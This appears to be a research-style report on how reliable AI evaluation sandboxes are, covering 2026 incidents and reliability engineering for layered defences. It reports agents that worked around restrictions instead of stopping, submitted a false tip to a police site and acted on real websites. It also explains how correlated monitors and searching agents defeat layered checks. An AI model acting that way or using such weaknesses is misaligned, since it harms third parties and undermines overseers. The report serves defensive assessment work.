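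Faulty tasks contributed to the incidents at both organisations. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that made the challenge seem unsolvable within the agent's permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs without this error. At Irregular, the internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable.

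That last model tried to abandon the task at least eight times, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's evaluation software prevented it. This fault appears to have been separate from the open network and in a different company's system. If the command to stop had worked, the open network might not have mattered. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and offered it a way to quit without penalty, it quit in every case within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

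### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, this time during its own evaluations and internal use. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

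In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. Anthropic classifies most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that a model which cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

In both cases, the models needed only a live website and a form, not hacking skill, so restricting internet access solely in cyber tests would not have prevented the incidents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This goes further than its August rules, which closed the network by default for cyber evaluations.

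Others have also closed their networks, at least for a time. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor in August that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and could now resume most of its work.

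### Independent reviews

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published an investigation of either set of incidents. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four cases, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident, but the two had not yet settled the scope.

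METR did publish a different review on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of the company's August report. The review was relatively light and based solely on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular says in its account whose job it was to check that the network was closed. An investigation with access to employees could help answer this. If each company thought the other had checked, the same gap could exist wherever a developer uses an outside evaluator. If Irregular had clearly accepted the task and ran out of time, the cause would be narrower, though it would still have affected all four developers.

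## Estimating how often layers fail together

The incidents of 2026 show that one cause can defeat several layers of a sandbox. To judge whether a sandbox meets a risk limit, an assessor needs to know how often this happens. Reliability engineers have three standard models for estimating the frequency of such failures, which they developed for redundant hardware such as pumps and valves. The mathematics is easy to apply to a sandbox, but it is harder to use the industrial data behind it.

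### The beta-factor model

Write n for the number of layers and Q for the probability that a given layer fails when the sandbox needs it, whatever the reason. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each layer's failures come from causes that defeat all n layers, and the rest are independent. The probability that all the layers fail together is then about

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

For the three layers in the earlier illustration, with Q = 0.01 but β = 0.05 instead of 0.1, the first term, which covers shared causes, is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The second term, which covers coincidence, is 0.0095³, or about 0.0000009. All three layers therefore fail together about 5 times in 10,000 demands. If they failed independently, the rate would be one in a million, about 500 times lower.

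Coincidence makes up less than 0.2% of that total, so the answer depends almost entirely on β and Q. Doubling β doubles the risk.

If a fault can go unnoticed, Q also depends on how long it lasts. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the shared part of the average failure probability for industrial safety systems as βλ(τ/2 + R), where λ is the rate of dangerous faults that nothing detects automatically, τ is the time between tests and R is the repair time. A fault that begins at a random moment lasts τ/2 on average before the next test. If staff opened a network by mistake twice a year (an invented figure), it would be open about 8% of the time with monthly tests and about 0.3% with daily ones, ignoring repair time.

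### Causes that reach only some of the layers

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always defeats every layer. The multiple Greek letter model allows for causes that defeat only some of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (NUREG/CR-4780, 1988) and the later guide NUREG/CR-5485 both include the second model.

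With three layers, β is the probability that the cause of one layer's failure also defeats at least one other layer. A second parameter, γ, is the probability that a cause which defeats at least two layers defeats all three. A fourth layer would require a third parameter, δ, and so on. The table applies the model to the same example, with γ = 0.5.

| What the cause defeats | Formula | Probability (illustration) |
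|---|---|---|
| One particular layer and no other | Q₁ = (1 − β)Q | 0.0095 |
| One particular pair and no other layer | Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q | 0.000125 |
| All three layers | Q₃ = βγQ | 0.00025 |

The formula for Q₂ contains a half because each layer belongs to two pairs. As a check, Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃ = 0.01, the total failure probability of one layer.

All three layers now fail together about 2.5 times in 10,000, and coincidences add only about 0.000004 to Q₃. This rate is half the earlier result because half of each layer's shared failures now come from causes that affect only one other layer. The beta-factor model is the special case in which γ = 1.

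The Greek letter model is sometimes more optimistic than the beta-factor model, but it gives a higher chance that at least two of the three layers fail, about 8.9 in 10,000 compared with 7.7. Shared causes account for 5% of each layer's failures in both models, but in the Greek letter model some of them defeat only two layers, so shared failures must happen more often to make up the 5%. If the sandbox needs two working layers to be safe, the beta-factor model underestimates the danger.

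The alpha-factor model describes the same failures in a form that is easier to estimate from records. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define αₖ as the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail. If Nₖ is the number of such events in the records of a three-layer system, then

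αₖ = Nₖ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

If engineers test all the layers at the same time, the probability that one cause defeats all three is

Q₃ = 3α₃Q / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃)

In the worked example, a record of 2,000 failure events would contain about 1,957 that affected one layer, 26 that affected two and 17 that affected all three. With these counts, the formulas again give about 2.5 in 10,000.

Only 43 of the 2,000 events, about 2%, involve a shared cause, but those events account for 103 of the 2,060 individual layer failures, or 5%. An assessor who mistook a published share of events for a share of layer failures would underestimate β by more than half.

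### Where industrial values of β come from

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures at American nuclear plants for the NRC. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) explains how analysts turn failure reports into alpha factors. Many events are ambiguous, perhaps because a component was only degraded or two failures occurred some time apart, so the analysts divide each of these events among the possibilities. For a group of three components, they might record 0.81 of an event with one failure, 0.18 of an event with two and 0.01 of an event with three.

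In experience from 1997 to 2015, groups of three components averaged β = 1.9% and γ = 0.245. This β is a share of failure events. The worked example counts by component instead, which would make β about 4%. With these averages, the three illustrative layers would fail together about 1.4 times in 10,000.

For an average pair of components in a nuclear plant, about 2% of failure events affect both. But for travelling screens, which keep debris out of the plant's cooling water, the figure is about 15% when the cause is extreme environmental stress. Ma, Zhang and colleagues find that environmental causes are two to three times as likely as the average cause to produce a shared failure, while faults inside a component are about half as likely. An agent under test is more like an environmental cause than an internal fault, because it can put pressure on every layer at once. The nuclear average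 is therefore probably too low for a sandbox, although the comparison does not show by how much.

Values of β borrowed from another field can be too low. The oil and gas industry took its values mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data until Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They suggested new values two to four times as high.

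| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and blowdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors and fire detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |

Results also varied widely between sites. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had what Hauge and colleagues call an excessive fraction. An assessor who applied an industry average to a particular sandbox could therefore be wrong, even if the average were right for sandboxes as a whole.

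Engineers without suitable records can use a scoring sheet in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, part of an international standard for electronic safety systems. They score how well a design defends against common causes, for example by separating its channels, and use tables to convert the score into β. The example in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* uses a β of 10% for pressure transmitters and 1–2% for the logic unit that processes their signals.

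A scoring sheet encourages designers to add defences and makes their assumptions visible. But the score measures precautions, so somebody has to check its conversion to a failure rate against experience. IEC (2010) describes Annex D as a method for hardware-related common-cause failures. Nobody appears to have calibrated a similar sheet for the software layers of a sandbox, so a score for those layers would have no known relation to the failure rate.

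### Layers that are not alike

All three models are usually applied to groups of similar components, which have roughly the same failure probability Q, but sandbox layers can have very different failure probabilities. Suppose a container fails once in 1,000 demands, a firewall once in 100 and a monitor once in 10. With β = 5%, the term βQ could be 0.00005, 0.0005 or 0.005, depending on which layer's Q is used. The largest value is impossible, because the three layers cannot fail together more often than the container fails.

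The standard formulas also treat every pair of layers as equally likely to share a cause. In a sandbox that uses AISI's Inspect software, one configuration file can control both the container and the network, while the staff on call may depend on neither. O'Connor and Mosleh criticise this kind of symmetry in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, and also object that the models apply a ratio from one system to another without accounting for each system's design.

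Nuclear engineers face a similar problem as they replace analogue controls with digital ones. Ma and colleagues distinguish common-cause failure in the usual sense, where redundant copies of the same digital system fail together, from cases where a single digital system fails and disables several functions. They recommend that analysts include this second kind of dependency directly in the plant model instead of covering it with a general parameter.

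OpenAI's package service was a dependency of the second kind, since the network boundary and the separation between runs both relied on it. An assessor who knows about such a service should give its failure a separate probability in the fault tree, as with the false belief S in the earlier example. β should then cover only unidentified shared causes, because including the known dependency in β as well would count it twice. Using β alone would hide the known dependency in an average.

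### What the 2026 incident counts measure

The incidents of 2026 supply some figures from real evaluations, but the rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000.

| Source of the count | Cases | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first review | 6 runs | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | 0.004% |
| Irregular | Not stated | Its advanced simulations | Below 0.01% |
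| AISI, July tests | 10 runs | 122 runs with a deliberately open network | 8.2% |

None of these figures is the failure rate of a layer. Anthropic's combines the chance that the network was open with the chance that a model then attacked something real. Anthropic does not say in how many of the 141,006 runs the network was open, so the six cases are consistent with very different failure rates for the network boundary. If the network was open in every run, the boundary failed every time and models misused the opening in 0.004% of runs. If it was open in only 60, the boundary failed in 0.04% of runs and models misused the opening in 10% of those 60.

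AISI's figure describes only what happened after the network was open. The same is true of Anthropic's replays, in which Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's site 69% of the time. These rates help estimate what an agent will do once a layer has failed, but not how often the layer fails, because the researchers started with the layer already missing. Running more replays from the same moment would not help estimate the chance that someone leaves another network open.

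Counting incidents per run can also mislead, because runs differ in length. Irregular's cases usually occurred hundreds of turns into a simulation, so a short run gave a model much less opportunity to cause an incident than a long one. An evaluator that moved to longer tasks could see its rate per run rise even if the sandbox stayed the same. The environment can also change even if the evaluator changes nothing. Irregular points out that people constantly register new domains, so a fictional company name that was safe last month may belong to a real website today.

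### When nothing has failed

Many evaluators would report no known failures. Statisticians have a simple way to interpret such a record, called the rule of three. Suppose an evaluator has carried out r independent trials of a layer, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ʳ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

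(1 − p)ʳ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/r

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials with no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that three layers fail together fewer than 5 times in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 6,000 trials without a joint failure. Showing that the rate is as low as one in a million, the rate expected if the layers failed independently, would take about three million.

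A run counts as a trial of a layer only if it places a demand on that layer. AISI's virtual machines remained secure throughout its 122 runs in July, but no agent tried to break out of them. The runs therefore included no trials of the virtual machines and can't be used to put an upper limit on their failure rate. Applying the rule of three to all 122 runs would wrongly give a limit of about 2.5%.

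### Why thousands of runs may be one trial

The rule of three also requires the trials to be independent. If 1,000 runs use the same environment, its network is normally open for all of them or for none. Those runs test the agent's behaviour 1,000 times but the network configuration only once. At the same confidence level, a single success shows only that the failure rate is at most 95%.

A standard correction converts r related runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

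effective number of runs = r / (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

Here c is the number of runs in each environment, and ρ measures how closely those runs' outcomes agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical outcomes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator has seen no failures in 100,000 runs divided equally among 50 environments.

| Correlation within an environment (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
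|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | About 500 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

For a network setting, ρ is close to 1, so the upper limit is about 2,000 times as high as one calculated from a simple count of runs. Even 50 may be too many if one team configured all the environments from the same template.

The correction also matters for records that contain failures. Anthropic attributes the open network in all six runs to one misunderstanding with Irregular. The usual 95% range for the rate, about 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 runs, assumes that the six runs were independent events. In estimating how often a developer and its evaluator misunderstand each other about a network, the six runs amount to one event. Nobody has published how many similar arrangements worked correctly, so the rate of such misunderstandings can't be calculated.

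### Missing cases

Incident counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed. If a search detects each failure with probability d and finds none in r independent runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(rd), not 3/r. The limit therefore doubles if the search detects half of all failures, and rises a hundredfold if it detects 1%.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two searches. If the searches are independent, the total number of cases is roughly the product of the two searches' counts divided by the number of cases found by both. Anthropic's first review found three incidents, and its later, wider search found the same three in those runs. The formula gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3, which would mean that neither search missed any. But AI models read the transcripts in both searches and may have had the same blind spots, so the searches, like sandbox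 layers, could have failed from a common cause.

The fourth incident lay outside the 141,006 runs, so even a perfect reading of their transcripts would have missed it.

Unnoticed failures make the incident rate look too low, but an estimate of β from public reports would probably be too high. The public mostly hears about cases in which every relevant layer failed. When only one layer fails, there is usually no visible harm, because another layer holds. If monitoring had caught Irregular's open network within an hour, the company might have closed it and published nothing.

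Suppose a layer fails 1,000 times, and 50 of these failures come from a cause that also defeats the other layers. The true β is then 5%. If all 50 joint failures become public but only one in 100 of the others does, the public record will contain 50 joint failures and about 10 single ones. An analyst who relied on that record would estimate β at over 80%.

### Can anyone defend a value of β today?

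No measured value of β for evaluation sandboxes is defensible yet. Published incident reports do not give the number of single-layer failures or the number of demands, and the industrial values are for different equipment under different conditions.

A statistician might suggest starting with the nuclear data and updating them as sandbox failures occur. For a pair of components, Ma and Kvarfordt give a starting distribution for α₂ with a mean of 2% and a 90% range from about 0.006% to 8%. After y failure events, of which x affected both components, the updated mean is

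(0.47 + x) / (22.9 + y)

The starting distribution therefore has as much weight as about 23 observed events. If an evaluator recorded one failure event and it affected both layers, the estimate would rise to about 6%. After five events that each affected only one layer, it would be 1.7%. In both cases, the estimate would still be based mostly on data from nuclear equipment. The NRC's analysts have the same difficulty with one type of feedwater pump. Only five plants have more than one, and there are almost no failures to learn from, so the estimates remain at or near their starting values.

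An assessor can still test how much a decision depends on β. With the three illustrative layers, β = 1% gives one joint failure in 10,000 demands and β = 20% gives 20. If the sandbox would be unacceptable at 1%, the assessor doesn't need the exact value. If it would be acceptable at 20%, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because an unidentified dependency could push β much higher. Even at 1%, joint failures are about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the layers failed independently. Multiplying the layers' failure rates together in effect assumes β = 0, which has less support than any value from 1% to 20%.

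To make better estimates, evaluators would need to record every layer failure, including those that did no harm because another layer worked. They would need to note when each failure began and ended, what caused it, and whether the other layers were working at the time. They would also need to count the demands on each layer and the separately configured environments, because the total number of runs cannot replace either count. The NRC's method of dividing ambiguous events would help with cases such as two layers that failed days apart.

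An estimate with a standard error of around 22% requires about 20 shared events. If 2% of failure events are shared, as in the worked example, that means recording roughly 1,000 failure events. The whole American nuclear industry recorded 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, and every component in the group failed completely in only 69 of them. The annual number of common-cause events fell from about 33 in the first five years to about three in the last four, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues now regard the shortage of events as one of the main obstacles to future estimates.

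No single evaluator is likely to collect that many failures, so evaluators would have to pool their records, as the six oil and gas installations did. Pooling would also reveal causes that no organisation can see in its own logs, such as the open network that four developers shared through Irregular.

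## Whether differently built layers fail independently

Nobody has measured how strongly failures in a sandbox's layers are correlated, but an evaluator can try to reduce the correlation by building the layers differently, which engineers call design diversity. Two copies of one firewall contain the same flaws, while two barriers that different teams wrote in different languages seem less likely to share them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus and the makers of several railway signalling systems adopted design diversity as software took over safety-critical functions. They found clear evidence that it improves reliability, but no agreement about how much.

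### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The case for the method depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

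Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

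The programs were individually reliable; six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

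The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or group of friends. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. At least two considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other students' programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

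Diversity still helped a great deal. In a sandbox, one working layer can be enough, so the relevant figure is how often all versions fail together. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million. That is about a fiftieth of a single program's failure rate (a beta factor of roughly 2%), but 36 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

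Averages hide large differences, however. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three programs from this experiment, using majority voting, were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An evaluator who builds one sandbox could be unlucky in the same way.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for several years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as saying that the programs were too small, the testing was inadequate and the development process was too casual to count as N-version programming. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. His group had produced six programs in six languages and found only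 one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused shared failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. They added that the UCLA papers did not report a test of independence, and that the study's specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

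Their best evidence was a replication by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team analysed 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. Systems of three programs failed about a thirtieth as often as single programs, so, as in the first experiment, diversity improved reliability even though the failures were linked.

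These programmers were all students and their programs were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial hypervisor. But the finding about unrelated faults is important for sandboxes, whose layers often share no code. A firewall and a monitor could each mishandle the same unusual kind of traffic, for different reasons, and fail at the same moment. An evaluator cannot easily rule this out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low.

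### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically how programs could fail together even if their authors had worked in complete isolation. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. A high θ means that the demand is hard for programmers in general. On any one demand, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

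P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over demands and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. The first term on the right is the probability under independence. The variance can't be negative, so the true probability is never lower than this term, and the two are equal only if every demand is equally hard.

Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given demand, is 0.1 on a tenth of demands and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails once in 100 demands. If versions failed independently, two would fail together once in 10,000 demands, but they do so once in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1²). When the first version fails, the demand must be one of the hard tenth, so the second version's chance of failure rises from 1% to 10%.

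The table compares three invented patterns of difficulty. In all of them, a single version fails once in 100 demands.

| Pattern of difficulty | Two versions fail together | Three versions fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of failure on every demand | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% chance on a tenth of demands, none elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain failure on 1% of demands, none elsewhere | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

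In the last row, the extra versions add nothing, even though nobody copied anyone else's work. Testing each version separately would give the same failure rate for all three rows.

The model is of little use for calculating the risk of a particular sandbox. To estimate θ, an evaluator would need many separately written versions of the same layer, which Littlewood and colleagues consider unrealistic outside an experiment. But the model does show that multiplying the failure rates of separately built versions makes the system look safer than it is whenever some demands are harder than others.

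### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions that engineers deliberately build by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same demands and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Differently built layers can therefore fail together less often than independent layers would. If method B in the earlier example had its 10% failure rate on a different tenth of demands from method A, the two versions would never fail together. If half of B's hard demands were also hard for A, they would fail together once in 2,000 demands, which is less often than two versions built by method A but still five times as often as independent versions would.

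Negative covariance is possible but seems rare. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation between the two universities' programs was positive. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation from another experiment, but they describe that experiment as rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

Building the second layer by a different method also helps little if that method is unreliable. Suppose a layer built by method B fails on 20% of easy demands and 20% of hard ones. That layer and one built by method A would both fail on one in 500 demands, compared with one in 1,000 for two layers built by method A.

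Keeping teams apart can make some mistakes harder to catch. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to limit communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, sandbox teams that never speak are less likely to copy each other's errors, but they are also less likely to discover a false assumption about each other's work.

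### Diversity against attackers

These results come from work on accidents. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that they also apply to attacks, as long as the analysis specifies the threat. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, only one of which has to work. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent. An intruder who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort. But a defect shared by all the servers removes nearly all the extra effort, and if corrupting one server can corrupt the rest, having 13 is worse than having one.

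The most relevant idea for a sandbox is what they call tailored diversity. The designer finds out which threats are most likely to get through one layer and chooses a next layer that is strong against them. This requires failure rates for each type of threat, because an overall rate hides the differences. Suppose half of all suspicious events involve the network and half involve files, and three hypothetical monitors each miss 20% of events overall.

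| Pair of monitors | Network events missed | File events missed | Events missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2% and 2% | 38% and 38% | 7.2% |
| Complementary | 2% and 38% | 38% and 2% | 0.8% |

The calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently within each type of event. Multiplying the overall rates would give 4% for both pairs, which is too low for the similar pair and too high for the complementary one.

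Records of known flaws partly support diversity. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, examined 18 years of published vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations shared few of them. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes a study of about 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007. That study concluded that mixing off-the-shelf products helps a system tolerate attacks. Both studies covered only known flaws, so they can't show how many undiscovered ones the products share.

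Different products can also share a weakness if the same people set them up. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that a common mistake by one group may cancel the benefit of using diverse software. A sceptical column in Communications of the ACM lists the assumptions behind the claim that more variety in operating systems would reduce vulnerability. One is redundancy, meaning that the system still works if one component fails. A mixture of products does not meet this assumption if an attacker needs to defeat only one of them. OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 had this weakness, because an agent could get out through the package service without breaking its container or virtual machine.

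### Stacking sandbox engines

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products that run code from AI agents. They looked for seven hardening layers, such as a system-call filter, a restriction on privileges and a cap on the number of processes, but could not test one because the host machine used an alternative to it.

| Product | Main barrier | Hardening layers active by default | Layers an operator can't add without changing the product's code |
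|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 4 | 1 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 2 | 0 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container | 1 | 5 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | 0 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov reject using the third column to rank the sandboxes by protection, which would put gVisor first and microsandbox last, because the same layers do different jobs in different sandboxes. In gVisor they are part of the main barrier, while in a microVM they supplement a hypervisor that already separates the agent from the host. All seven layers are also features of the host's Linux kernel, so they would all fail together if an agent took over that kernel.

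One line of Daytona's code configures every sandbox to start in a privileged mode, and this setting prevents operators from adding four of the layers. An assessor who treated the four as separate options would miss the shared cause that rules them all out.

Engines with little code in common can still be vulnerable together because of how they are updated. When researchers coordinated the disclosure of flaws, the engines' developers typically released fixes at about the same time, but products built on those engines lagged behind by zero to more than 471 days. An evaluator who stacked two unrelated engines and updated both through the same slow process could leave both with publicly known flaws for months.

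An unusual engine may share fewer flaws with the rest of the sandbox, but fewer people will have examined it. Libkrun, the engine inside microsandbox, has no published vulnerabilities, but it also has no public fuzzing programme (automated testing with unexpected inputs) and no academic study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore treat its clean record as missing evidence and do not rank it on this measure. Their study shows which layers are present and which an operator could add, but they did not test how often the layers fail together.

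### Monitors made from language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the practice again. Evaluators can diversify monitoring just as cheaply by having a second model check what the first one approved. How much this helps depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

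*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

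The 60% figure describes only cases where both models are wrong, so it is not a failure rate for a pair of monitors. Two monitors that can only raise an alarm or stay silent fail together whenever both miss the same event. Nobody can calculate the rate of these shared misses from answers to test questions. The figure is still a reason to doubt that a second monitor is independent because it comes from a different company.

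Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models while adjusting for the fact that accurate models often agree because both are right. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favoured models similar to itself. If monitors behave in the same way, the worst choice of monitor would be a model closely related to the agent it watches.

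The same problem affects how tests are built. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider using agents to generate new security tasks for other agents, and warn that the tasks will become biased if both groups of agents share blind spots. They recommend varying the models, training data and tools, but do not expect this to remove the bias completely.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines shared failures among alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model's behaviour safe. It compares seven techniques with seven failure modes, the conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, using several would give no more protection than using one. The comparison is based on analysis of the techniques, not on measured failure rates. It is relevant to a sandbox when the evaluator relies on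 both the agent's willingness to follow instructions and a monitor model trained by methods similar to the agent's.

If the first monitor is a language model, a different kind of monitor may add more protection than a second language model. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at any outside connection would do so even if the agent mistakenly explained that the connection was simulated. Anthropic's monitor accepted that explanation when it reviewed the Irregular transcripts. However, the rule would miss harmful actions inside the sandbox, which a language model might catch.

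### An agent that looks for weak points

The models described so far treat demands as arriving at random, but an agent under test may search for the ones a layer handles badly. A layer that correctly handles 99.9% of ordinary traffic gives little protection if the agent can find the other 0.1% and use it every time.

The mathematics supports this objection, because θ(x) is an average over all the versions that programmers might have written, whereas an evaluator has particular layers in place. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a particular program either fails on a given demand or does not. An agent searching for failures therefore needs only one demand that defeats both layers. The rarity of such demands in normal use affects only how long the search takes.

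Repeated attempts cause a further problem even if the layers are independent. Suppose each of two layers fails on one attempt in 100. If a single attempt had to defeat both, an agent would need 10,000 attempts on average. But if it can defeat the first layer, keep its position and then start on the second, it needs only about 200. The evaluator can still multiply probabilities, but each must be the chance that a layer fails at some point in the run, given the number of attempts the agent can make. With 200 attempts at each layer, that chance is about 87% per layer and 75% for both.

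Littlewood and Strigini answer a more general form of the objection, that probability has no place in security because attacks are deliberate. They reply that both sides have to reason with probabilities, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and the defender is uncertain about the attacker. This is a good argument for using probability, but it does not justify using a failure rate measured with random inputs. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively, and suggest that the time to the first successful intrusion may be a better measure.

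Complementary layers are a more practical answer. In the earlier table, an agent that always chose the type of event the monitors handled worst would get past the similar pair about 14% of the time, but it would get past the complementary pair 0.8% of the time whichever type it chose. Diversity can therefore help more against an agent that searches for weaknesses than against random events, provided the evaluator selects layers for their worst-case performance. The agent could still find a narrower type of event that both monitors miss, so complementary layers reduce the advantage of searching but don't eliminate it.

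Abdelnabi and colleagues propose measuring security by the cost of an attack. An evaluator could tell agents to attack the test environment and treat it as effectively secure if, for example, none has succeeded after spending $10,000. The researchers acknowledge that this is no guarantee. The test does measure what a searching agent can find, but the result may not hold for the next model, which could do the same work for less.

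### Capability as a shared cause

The Eckhardt–Lee formula can also describe how a more capable agent makes every technical layer more likely to fail, if the average is taken over agents of different capability instead of demands of different difficulty.

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is much stronger than expected. Each of three layers fails in 1% of evaluations with an ordinary model and in 30% with a strong one, and for a given model the failures are independent. Each layer then fails 3.9% of the time on average, and multiplying the three averages gives about a 6 in 100,000 chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.3³, or about 27 in 10,000, which is about 45 times as high. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the model is strong.

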